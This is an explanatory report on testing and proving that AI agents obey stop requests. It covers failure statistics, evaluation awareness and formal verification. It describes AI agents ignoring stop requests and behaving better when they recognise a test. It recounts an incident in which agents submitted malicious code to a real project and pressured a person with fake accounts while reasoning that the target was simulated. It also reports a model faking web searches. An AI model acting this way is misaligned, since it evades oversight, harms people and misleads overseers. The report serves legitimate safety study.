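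A program can do much of this searching, for example by generating variations of a request, keeping those that bring the agent closest to continuing, and varying them again. Biyani and colleagues suggest an automated search for forged stop requests that agents accept. A search is the best way to disprove a claim that an agent always stops, because one genuine failure is enough. That failure also gives the designer a specific fault to repair.

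If an agent ignores 20% of stop requests when its logs are damaged, and logs are damaged for 0.1% of requests, these failures add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate of ignored requests. Testers therefore shouldn't report 20% as the overall rate, and they have to get the frequency of damaged logs from the operational profile. A search that finds no failures is even harder to interpret, because either the agent is reliable or the search is weak. Testers can check the search by planting a few faults in a copy of the agent and seeing whether the search finds them. Finding them would still be only limited evidence that the search can find other kinds of faults.

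### Using evidence from before the tests

Bayesian reliability methods combine the test results with what the company already knew, which the zero-failure bound leaves out. Suppose a new model either always stops when asked or fails to stop for 1% of requests. A model with the 1% failure rate would still pass 300 trials in a row 4.9% of the time.

If the company gave each possibility equal odds beforehand, a clean run of 300 trials leaves a 4.7% chance that the model is the bad one. If it started with only a 5% suspicion, the same run leaves a 0.26% chance. Starting from equal odds, the company would need about 290 more clean trials to reach 0.26%, which could be expensive.

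But the company has to justify its starting opinion. Littlewood and Strigini considered how someone with no earlier view of a development method should judge it after it has succeeded in all n attempts. The probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight obedient models in a row would therefore justify 90% confidence that the ninth will be obedient, not 95%. Even this assumes that the ninth resembles the others, and they found no convincing measure of similarity between software products.

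Confidence that a failure rate is low still leaves some chance that it is high. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that claims about reliability are rarely certain and will continue to depend partly on expert judgement. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a stop control fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If the expert assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that it always fails, the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1%. To claim a much lower chance, the expert needs a reason to rule out the worst cases, such as a successful test of the installed control.

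### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A pass or a failure does not show how close the result was. An agent that stopped may have had a one-in-a-million chance of continuing, or a one-in-ten chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, considers the probability that each prompt will produce the unwanted behaviour, and makes its forecasts from the prompts with the highest probabilities. It forecasts more general kinds of behaviour than an earlier method by Wu and Hilton, which forecast the chance of one specific token.

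As a simplified example, suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ignoring a stop request in the most dangerous of 100 test contexts. In the most dangerous of 1,000 contexts, the chance is 1 in 10,000, and in the most dangerous of 10,000, it is 1 in 1,000. If this pattern continues, the chance would be 1 in 10 in the most dangerous of a million contexts. The company would have good reason to expect failures at that scale even if every test so far had passed.

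A zero-failure bound does not give such a warning, so forecasting is especially useful to a supplier whose model will handle far more requests than anyone can test. But testers need the model's output probabilities or many repeated samples, and both are harder to obtain for a series of actions than for a single reply. The forecast also assumes that the worst contexts in use follow the pattern found in the tests. One new kind of context could break that pattern, as could a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

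## When a system can tell a test from real use

Every estimate in the previous section assumes that the server agent responds to a stop request the same way in real use as in a test. That assumption is safe for the relay that cuts the network connection, because the relay receives the same signal in both cases. But a language model's response depends on its whole context, which may include signs of a test, such as a customer with an obviously invented name.

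Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A survey, *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, warns that it can make test results misrepresent how the model behaves outside the test.

### A stop that fails twenty times as often in use

Suppose the agent ignores 2% of stop requests on live servers and in tests it does not recognise, but only 0.1% in tests it recognises. The measured failure rate then depends on what proportion of the tests it recognises.

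| Tests recognised | Measured failure rate | Real rate divided by measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 1 |
| 50% | 1.05% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 0.29% | 6.9 |
| All | 0.1% | 20 |

If the agent recognises every test, 3,000 trials will produce about three failures, and the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.26%. The same number of real requests would produce about 60 failures, a rate of about 2%. The gap arises because the agent behaves differently when tested, so running more trials would only give a more precise estimate of its failure rate under test.

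At 90% recognition, the 300 unrecognised trials produce about six failures and the other 2,700 about three. A tester who could separate the two groups would see that the failure rate is much higher when the agent does not recognise the test. The tester could try excluding every trial in which the agent's output mentions a test. If the agent mentions it in only a third of the tests it recognises, this removes 900 trials and leaves 2,100 with about eight failures, a rate of 0.37%. That is slightly higher than the 0.29% rate across all trials, but still far below the 2% rate in unrecognised trials.

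A system that recognizes a test can also appear less controllable than it is in real use. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes treated a stop request as part of a puzzle in its reasoning. An agent that does this may ignore the request during the test but obey it in real use.

### How well models recognise tests

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term "evaluation awareness" to Needham and colleagues, who published the first systematic measurement of it in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The usual score for this task is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents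 at work.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the transcripts and questions differ.

The choice of transcripts and questions can change the results. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that using a fixed set of questions lowered a model's score by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for that model. They also found that every model rated real-use transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. A benchmark that mixes transcripts from different models may therefore partly measure how natural each model's writing style looks.

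A model's score for sorting transcripts into tests and real use also doesn't show whether it would notice a test unprompted while working. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured both at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 classified the model's finished transcripts, and a monitor searched its written reasoning for signs that it had identified a test. The researchers also counted "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the oversight process works.

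| GPT-5.2 | Traditional tests (%) | Real use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy classified the transcript as a test | 98.9–100 | 5.38 |
| Reasoning mentioned an alignment test (alignment tests only) | 1.2–26.8 | 0.018 |
| Reasoning included metagaming | 0.84–76.0 | 0.12 |

When asked, the model could identify almost every test, but its own reasoning mentioned being tested in about a quarter of cases at most. Some of the difference may arise because the question raises the possibility of a test. Even so, a tester who counts only mentions will probably underestimate how often the model recognizes a test. The copies of the model used as classifiers relied mainly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

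Training can make a model mention testing more often. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reported that such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one model in the same training run. In January 2026, the evaluation company Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment. But the model mentioned testing so often that Apollo did not think its results provided much evidence, according to a passage from Anthropic's documentation quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

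In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. However, AISI could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

### Experiments that change the recognition

A model could recognise every test and still stop as reliably as it would if it recognised none of them. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to vary whether the model recognises the test, keep the task the same and see whether the behaviour changes.

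*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes such an experiment on a model that researchers had trained to produce a marker in tests. Adding a line to the model's instructions saying that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, while a line saying that it was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because people can also test a deployed model. Writing "these are live servers" into the server agent's instructions therefore does not rule out a test.

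Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to use type hints, which are optional labels for kinds of data, in its Python code only during evaluations. Adding a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers, to the model's internal activations made it act during evaluations as if it were in deployment.

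In both experiments, the researchers had trained the difference in behaviour into the model. The results show that the methods can detect such a difference, but not how often one arises in ordinary training. OpenAI has written that commercial models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a steering vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness may overlap with the model's internal representation of refusal. The model might then refuse fewer requests even if its recognition of tests had nothing to do with the change. Testers could check for this in the server agent by applying the same vector to records of ordinary work. If the stop rate changes just as much there, the vector is probably affecting obedience directly.

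The effect also depends on what the model's reasoning describes as the test's purpose. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied Qwen3-32B, which they had not trained to behave differently in tests. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. To check whether these descriptions caused the difference, they inserted such statements at the start of the reasoning in runs that had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 statements shifted compliance in the predicted direction.

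Zhuang and Aranguri did not test stop requests, but by analogy, an agent might stop more readily if it reasoned that its obedience was being tested, and less readily if it reasoned that the test was whether it could finish a difficult job. A single figure for evaluation awareness would not distinguish these cases, so testers can't use it to correct a measured failure rate.

### Replays of the July incident

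An incident at AISI led to a similar experiment under more realistic conditions. In late July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of seven models on two simulated company networks. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews) reports that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, agents using Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a person into approving it, but the attempt failed.

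In October, AISI published a study of replays from partway through the incident. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far. They either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In some replays, they edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model often agreed that an attack would be harmful.

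The model attacked whether or not its context described the target as a real person. On one reading, recognition made no difference, so the model's behaviour in the test was a fair guide to its behaviour in use. On the other, the edit failed to change what the model treated as true in its reasoning, where it often concluded, wrongly, that the target was simulated. If so, the replays don't show what the model would have done had it treated the target as real.

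The Indian Express reports that AISI found evidence of "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue. The model wrongly argued that real targets were simulated, but never the reverse. This suggests that it may have claimed to be in a simulation to justify the attack, rather than attacking because it believed the claim, although AISI cautioned that written reasoning alone cannot establish what drove the model. In either case, a true and explicit statement in the agent's context was not an effective control.

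Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays and more often stated that they were in a test. They may have attacked less because Anthropic had made them safer, or because they recognised the replay. If they recognised it, the lower rate is weak evidence of how they would behave in real use.

Anthropic's results complicate the second interpretation. In September, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a simulated replica of one of its incidents with Mythos 5. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had. They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better in a setting they treated as real. But Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that a real person was simulated, and a newer model could make the same mistake. Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world.

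Researchers could help decide between these interpretations by making the replays progressively harder to recognise. If the newer models' attack rate rose as recognition fell, recognition would explain at least part of the improvement. If the attack rate stayed low, the case that the models had become safer would be much stronger.

Testers need a rule for scoring an agent that does harm while claiming that nothing is real. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) instructs its grader, when in doubt, to assume a real deployment in which the tools do what they appear to do. If the server agent ignores a stop request, that should count as a failure whatever reason the agent gives.

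### Building tests from real work

Removing a few obvious clues from a test does little to disguise it. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* describes attempts to edit scenarios that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, easily recognised as tests. The edits made only a modest difference because many of the clues were in the scenarios' style and structure.

An agent may also find clues that the testers did not know they had left. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an OpenClaw agent in an isolated environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

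Tests may be easier to make realistic if they start from something real. In *LURE*, Ivanov and Africa (2026) replay realistic records of agents at work and add the test prompt at the end. They measured realism by searching for mentions of testing and by having other models estimate how likely each transcript was to be a test. On these measures, their tests were substantially harder to distinguish from real use than common benchmarks, and could come close to real conversations. They used the method to test for scheming, sabotage of safety research and flattery of users.

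A session with a realistic history can still look like a test if its ending is unusual. In ShutdownMod, adding a stop request made the developers' sessions look much more like tests. Testers therefore have to add the request before measuring how well the system recognizes tests, and the request should resemble those the company's engineers actually send.

Ivanov argues that a model may come to expect tests even in real use, and that this would be an acceptable side effect. A test is informative if the model treats it the same way as real use, even if it suspects that both are tests.

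OpenAI's method takes conversations with a released model, removes everything after one of the user's messages, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. It doesn't need an added prompt. Williams and colleagues introduced an early version, called production evaluations, in December 2025. The fuller study in 2026 analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

On all three measures in the table above, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use, so at most about 14% of them looked like tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and nearly all traditional tests. If the server agent ignores 0.1% of stop requests when a situation looks like a test, and enough of the others to make its failure rate in real use 2%, a traditional test would measure a failure rate of about 0.12% and a simulated one at least 1.8%. This calculation assumes that the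 agent acts on what a separate copy can detect, which the OpenAI study did not show.

A test that is hard to recognise can still misestimate how often a model misbehaves. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. After release, the rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The simulation was better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

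Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because each command may depend on the state of a server that has since changed. OpenAI used another model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools. It gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. When a judging model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked those aids, the judging model chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

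The server company could use the same approach, but its records contain few stop requests, so it would have to add more, and the additions might reveal the test. The records also come from the old model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style still affected judgements after they had regenerated the last nine messages. They recommend using records from the same family of models as the one under test.

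### Unannounced tests on live systems

Testing a system in real use is the surest way to make the test realistic, but this is unacceptable for most dangerous behaviour. Williams and colleagues note that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to predict.

Stop controls are unusual because they can be tested with real stops. If the engineer on duty pauses a real job, the work has to wait, so the agent has no false scenario to detect. If the company paused one job in 100 at random, 20,000 jobs would provide 200 such trials. A control that failed 2% of the time would have a 98% chance of failing at least once in those trials.

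A random pause could do damage if it stops the agent halfway through moving a database, but if the company excludes such jobs, it won't learn how the agent responds to pauses during them. Most random pauses will also interrupt an agent that is working well, whereas the pause requests that matter most come when it is doing harm, so the company still needs to test those requests on the replica servers.

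The people affected also have a claim to be consulted. Customers whose work may be delayed could agree in advance without knowing the dates, as the engineers in the drills did. The maintainer of the software project in AISI's incident was not given that choice. AISI had deliberately tested under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Such conditions let a test reveal more but also increase the harm an escape can do.

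Lu proposes relaxing safeguards only inside an outer boundary that stays in force throughout the test, and stopping the test if it could affect real people or systems outside. Lu also recommends sending monitoring results only to the human evaluators, because feedback to the agent could reveal that it is being tested. The boundary has to hold even if the agent detects the monitoring.

### Real situations that no test can imitate

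Even if the company makes its tests so realistic that the agent never recognises one, the agent might still recognise some real situations as real. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* argues that this is the greater danger with an AI that pursues goals of its own. Such an AI could pass every test, without recognising any of them, by behaving well by default and misbehaving only when it had strong evidence that its actions had real consequences.

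In the numerical example, the 2% of real stop requests that the agent ignores might all come from situations too detailed or expensive to stage, in which case the measured failure rate would be zero. More realistic tests would help only if they reproduced those situations, and the most serious ones are often the hardest to reproduce.

This argument is about a possible AI, and the essay reports no experiment in which a model behaved this way. A critic in the comments accepts the general concern but doubts that "deployment awareness" is the right thing to measure. A model might respond to something narrower, such as whether anyone is monitoring it or whether it is running at a particular organisation. Evidence that it cannot identify real use in general could then give false confidence.

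The objection leaves testers worse off, since they cannot list every feature of a situation that might affect a model's response. It matters much less for a stop that revokes the agent's passwords from outside, because a test of that stop remains informative as long as the agent cannot tamper with the mechanism.

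## What mathematical proof can and cannot add

A stop mechanism outside the language model is the easiest part of the server agent to reason about mathematically, because it is conventional software with few states. An engineer can prove that it works for every sequence of commands, including sequences that no tester would think to try. But the proof is about a simplified description of the software, so it holds for the real system only if the system matches that description.

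### Checking every state of the control software

Model checking automates this kind of proof. An engineer gives a program called a model checker a description of the system's states and transitions, and a property that must always hold. The checker starts from the initial state, follows every transition and records each new state until it finds no more new states. If the property holds in every state, it holds for runs of any length, because a longer run can only revisit states the checker has already examined.

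For the server agent's five states, the checker would confirm almost instantly that every state except "stopped" has a "stop" transition and that no command leads out of "stopped", but a person could read both facts from the table of commands. Model checking becomes more useful when the description includes how the parts communicate. Suppose a gateway on each server passes on the agent's instructions only while open. The control software sends the gateway an open signal when it accepts "resume" and a close signal when it accepts "pause" or "stop". The network can delay any signal.

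The property to check is that a gateway which has closed after a stop stays closed. Starting from a paused agent and a closed gateway, the checker finds this violation:

| Event | State in the control software | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer sends "resume", but the network delays the signal to open | working | closed |
| The engineer sends "stop" | stopped | closed |
| The signal to close arrives | stopped | closed |
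| The delayed signal to open arrives | stopped | open |

The console now displays "stopped" while the agent is free to work. The control software made only permitted transitions, so it could have passed a test of all thirty combinations of state and command. The draft *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3, 2025) uses the term "counterexample" for a path like this one that leads to a violation.

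The designer could make the gateway ignore any signal to open that arrives between a stop and the next launch. The checker would then find that a signal delayed until after that launch could start an agent that should be waiting in "idle". Labelling each signal with the launch it belongs to removes that fault too.

The number of states can grow very fast. One server has at most 60 combinations, from five software states, two gateway states and six possible sets of up to two signals in transit. With forty servers, each with its own gateway and signals, the maximum is about 1.3 × 10⁷¹. ISO/IEC calls this state-space explosion and lists several ways to shrink the description. Here the gateways do not affect one another, so the engineer can check one and apply the result to all forty.

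### What has to be true for the proof to apply

A proof applies to the real system only if its description of that system includes everything that affects the result. If the real network can hold three signals in transit, a proof that assumes at most two does not cover it. The proof must also establish the right property. Proving that a gateway stays closed after every stop, for example, does not show that the server's own scheduler won't run a deletion the agent had already scheduled.

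The engineer also relies on other software. If the proof covers the control software's source code, a faulty compiler could still turn that code into a program that behaves differently. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers using AI models found new bugs in the Rust compiler and in the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the operating system's core runs them. They also found a flaw in Caliptra, a chip security component, that could let it run unverified firmware.

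A program may not match what was proved about it, even when the same team writes both the program and the proof. Anthropic's FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. This could help the company detect whether a supplier has replaced the model that passed the stop tests with a cheaper one. The team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. But according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team does not promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

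FlashProve also needed about 72 times as much computing per GPU as ordinary use of the model, so for now it suits spot checks better than continuous use. It establishes which model is running, but the company would still need separate evidence that this model obeys a request to stop.

### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a small verified component monitors a larger unverified one, such as a language model, and switches to a safe fallback when necessary. Developers do not have to prove anything about the model as long as the monitor and the fallback work whatever the model outputs.

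*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version in which a "judge" program checks each output of an AI model and replaces any it rejects with a standard output that it accepts. The combined system then always produces an output the judge accepts, provided that the model always produces an output and the judge always either accepts or rejects it. The paper identifies defining the judge as the main practical difficulty.

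For an agent, the judge has to consider more than one output at a time. If it checks each deletion of an old backup separately, it might correctly accept each one and still let the agent delete all of them. The monitor could instead count the remaining backups and block the deletion of the last one.

A monitor can also detect a problem correctly but switch to the fallback too late. Suppose the agent can write two gigabytes a second to a disk, and a database on that disk fails if free space drops below 10 gigabytes. The monitor checks the disk every five seconds, and the fallback takes three seconds to block further writing. The agent could write 16 gigabytes in those eight seconds, so the monitor has to switch when free space is down to 26 gigabytes. The calculation also needs an enforced limit on the writing speed, because a malfunctioning agent may write faster than anyone has observed.

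The fallback must be safe in every situation where the monitor might use it. Blocking all writes protects a full disk but could leave a database half moved. The agent must also be unable to bypass the monitor, alter it or falsify its readings. If any of these conditions fails, even a flawless proof of the monitor's code does not guarantee that the servers are safe.

### Machine-checked proofs of real software

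For decades, proving such things about real code took too much skilled labour for most projects. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed how much of this labour AI can now do. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines in total, 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

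The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical statements and proved them. Each proof covers every input up to a set size. Fuzzing could not try every possible 1,000-byte input, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ of them.

The work also found bugs that tests had missed for years. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. When Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and proved the new version correct.

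A separate program, Rocq, checked Claude's proofs, so nobody had to check them line by line. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof an especially good use of language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the progress somewhat. The seL4 proof shows that the system does what a detailed specification requires. The new proofs cover narrower properties, such as that a test program cannot crash with a memory error. A library could meet that standard and still give wrong answers. The proofs also apply only to single-threaded programs running on one type of processor in a model of Linux.

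AI can prove more demanding properties too. In *AlphaProof Code*, a Google DeepMind project, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor's instructions. The proof checker can't verify that those 26,000 lines describe what people want, so human experts reviewed the specifications.

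The project took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that most of the effort went into specifications. The researchers also put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved each altered version insecure. A company could check its own specification the same way, by putting the delayed "resume" fault back into the server agent's control software. If the proof still succeeded, the specification would be missing something.

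Reducing the work needed for proofs matters a great deal for control mechanisms, because they are small and have to work when everything else has failed. A company could then prove that no message from the agent can reopen a closed gateway, and repeat the proof after every update. If it proved this for the compiled program, it would also no longer have to trust the compiler. However, the control software handles signals from several places at once, and the delayed "resume" fault depends on their order. Proofs limited to single-threaded programs would not cover that fault, so the company would still need a model checker or a proof method that handles concurrent events.

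### Proofs about an agent that learns

None of these proofs establishes how the agent itself will behave. An agent that learns from experience might learn to avoid being stopped, even if nobody intended it to. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They considered an agent that learns by reinforcement, choosing actions to earn as much reward as possible, while an operator sometimes overrides its choices. Orseau and Armstrong call such an agent safely interruptible if its behaviour eventually becomes what would have been best in a world without interruptions.

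Suppose the server agent earns 10 points for completing a database move and 4 for installing an update, and engineers interrupt 70% of the moves. The average reward for attempting a move is then 3 points. An agent that learns from this average will avoid database moves, because the interruptions have lowered their average reward below that of updates.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that one common method, Q-learning, is safely interruptible under suitable conditions. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, even if an operator imposes a different one. Halfway through a move, the best next action is to finish it, so the move keeps its value of 10. A related method, Sarsa, learns from the action that actually follows, so interruptions distort its estimates. A small change corrects this.

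The result is about behaviour in the limit of unlimited learning, and it assumes that the interruption always works. It does not show that an agent able to reason about its off switch would leave the switch alone. It also does not apply directly to the server agent, because that agent's language model normally does not learn during use.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a stronger result about an idealised agent that maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The scores reward deferring to a human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. In a one-step game, the deference score is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval, so acting without approval lowers that score's contribution to the sum by twice its weight. If the weight is large enough that the other scores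 can never make up the loss, the best policy is always to wait.

Nayebi's extension to many steps applies only to agents that ignore almost everything more than a step or two ahead, so it does not cover an agent that plans a database move. Let γ be the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now, and let α₁ to α₄ be the weights on the four safety scores, from largest to smallest. One condition of the theorem requires a safety margin, which is at most α₄, to exceed 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄)γ/(1 − γ). Because α₄ is the smallest weight, this is possible only if γ is below 1/9. Scaling up all the weights does not help, because both sides of the inequality grow together.

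### What neural-network verifiers can establish

Other methods analyse a trained network directly. Most verifiers try to prove that every input in a limited range leads to an acceptable output, for example that slightly lightening or darkening a picture of a dog never changes its classification. According to ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the standard on formal methods for neural networks, the result may be a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

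Suppose the company uses a tiny neural network as an alarm. If the agent deletes x files a second, one neuron outputs x − 1 and another outputs x − 2, with any negative result replaced by zero. The alarm sounds when the first output minus the second is positive. The company wants to prove that the alarm sounds at every rate from 3 to 5 files a second.

Abstract interpretation tracks ranges instead of exact values. One neuron's output lies between 2 and 4 and the other's between 1 and 3. These ranges show only that the difference is between −1 and 3, so the result is inconclusive. A constraint solver tracks how the two outputs are related and finds that the difference is always exactly 1, which proves that the alarm sounds.

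The DTS 42119-3 draft calls a method sound if a property holds whenever the method reports that it does, and complete if the method confirms every property that holds. Abstract interpretation is sound but may be incomplete, as with this alarm, and this trade-off lets it handle larger networks. ISO/IEC describes solvers as typically complete and more precise, but harder to scale and potentially unsound in some cases.

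Solvers are harder to scale because each neuron of this kind has two cases, depending on whether its output is zero. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations, though good solvers rule out most of them without checking each one. ISO/IEC notes that verifying deep networks is NP-hard in general. This means that an efficient method for every network could also be used to efficiently solve every problem in a large class that includes many puzzles and scheduling problems. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, but a tool may still verify a particular network quickly.

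Most networks in the verifiers' annual public competition up to 2024 had between thousands and millions of parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Anthropic tested FlashProve on a language model with 400 billion parameters.

Even a verifier that could handle the largest language model would need a mathematical description of every sentence that amounts to a genuine request to stop, and nobody has one. Engineers can write such a description for a range of deletion rates or a slightly darker picture. For the foreseeable future, verifiers will probably be more useful for small networks in the server agent's monitor than for the agent's language model.

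ISO/IEC presents formal methods as a complement to testing and says that the more thorough ones generally need more expertise. The wording on formal methods in DTS 42119-3 may change, because the document is not yet final. The first draft went to a vote in July 2025, and the committee took it back in October. ISO/IEC registered a second draft for formal approval on 6 February 2026, and that is the most recent version listed (ISO/IEC, 2026).

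### Why no verifier works for every program

A more fundamental argument holds that nobody can build a general verifier for AI, however fast computers become. It starts from the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will eventually finish on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always do this correctly. Rice's theorem extends his result to every property of program behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as never ignoring a stop command.

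*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to an AI far more capable than any human. It assumes that the AI can run any program and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. It also requires the verifier to decide correctly, in finite time, whether any given program will do harm on any given input.

Suppose such a verifier existed. We could then take any program and write a second one that runs it to the end and then does harm. The second program does harm if and only if the first one finishes, so the verifier would solve the halting problem. Since Turing proved that impossible, the verifier cannot exist.

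Nayebi uses the same construction for corrigibility. For any program, there is an agent that breaks a rule of corrigibility if the program finishes, and does nothing if it never finishes. So no verifier can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break a rule. Nayebi is mainly concerned with agents that an attacker has modified, where the verifier can't rely on the original design.

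The problem becomes decidable if the verifier considers only a fixed number of steps, because it could then in principle examine every possible run. Nayebi also states that a randomised method can check this bounded case efficiently, but an efficient check by sampling can show only that the chance of a violation is probably small, with the same statistical limits as any other set of tests. For example, an agent might guess the answer to a logic puzzle with 100 yes-or-no variables and break a rule only if the guess is correct. If the puzzle has one solution, the agent breaks the rule about once in 10³⁰ runs, and a sample of runs will almost certainly miss it. Deciding whether the chance is exactly zero means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, which is NP-hard in general.

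One objection to these impossibility results is that real computers have finite memory, whereas Turing's proof allows unlimited memory. Melo and colleagues accept that a finite computer is decidable in principle, but point out that the number of possible states doubles with each added bit of memory. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the impossibility to the class of all finite hardware configurations. This closes a gap in the theory, but a company only needs to verify its agent on the servers it owns.

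The undecidability results rule out a method that works for every program, but they still allow proofs about a program designed to be provable. Melo and colleagues propose starting with components that have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations and always finishes. An agent that runs such a network in a loop might never finish, but a step counter that ends the loop after 10,000 steps guarantees that it stops.

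The title of the 2025 journal article *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* overstates its result. If an agent is guaranteed to halt, its other properties are decidable in principle. Checking them could still take far too long, and the check could show that the agent is unsafe.

Alfonseca and colleagues object that restricted programs would be no use for the hardest problems facing society, because a superintelligent machine would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. This may be true of the AI itself. They also accept that approximate methods can help with the problem, though with a small but nonzero error rate.

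Engineers can make an agent stoppable without predicting what it will do. They can prove that a closed gateway passes no instructions, and the proof holds for any program on the other side, including one whose behaviour no verifier could determine. The agent can be as general as its designers like, provided that all its actions go through the gateway. Undecidability still matters in deciding when to close the gateway, because an automatic monitor that always reaches a verdict and never misses a harmful program must sometimes stop a harmless one.
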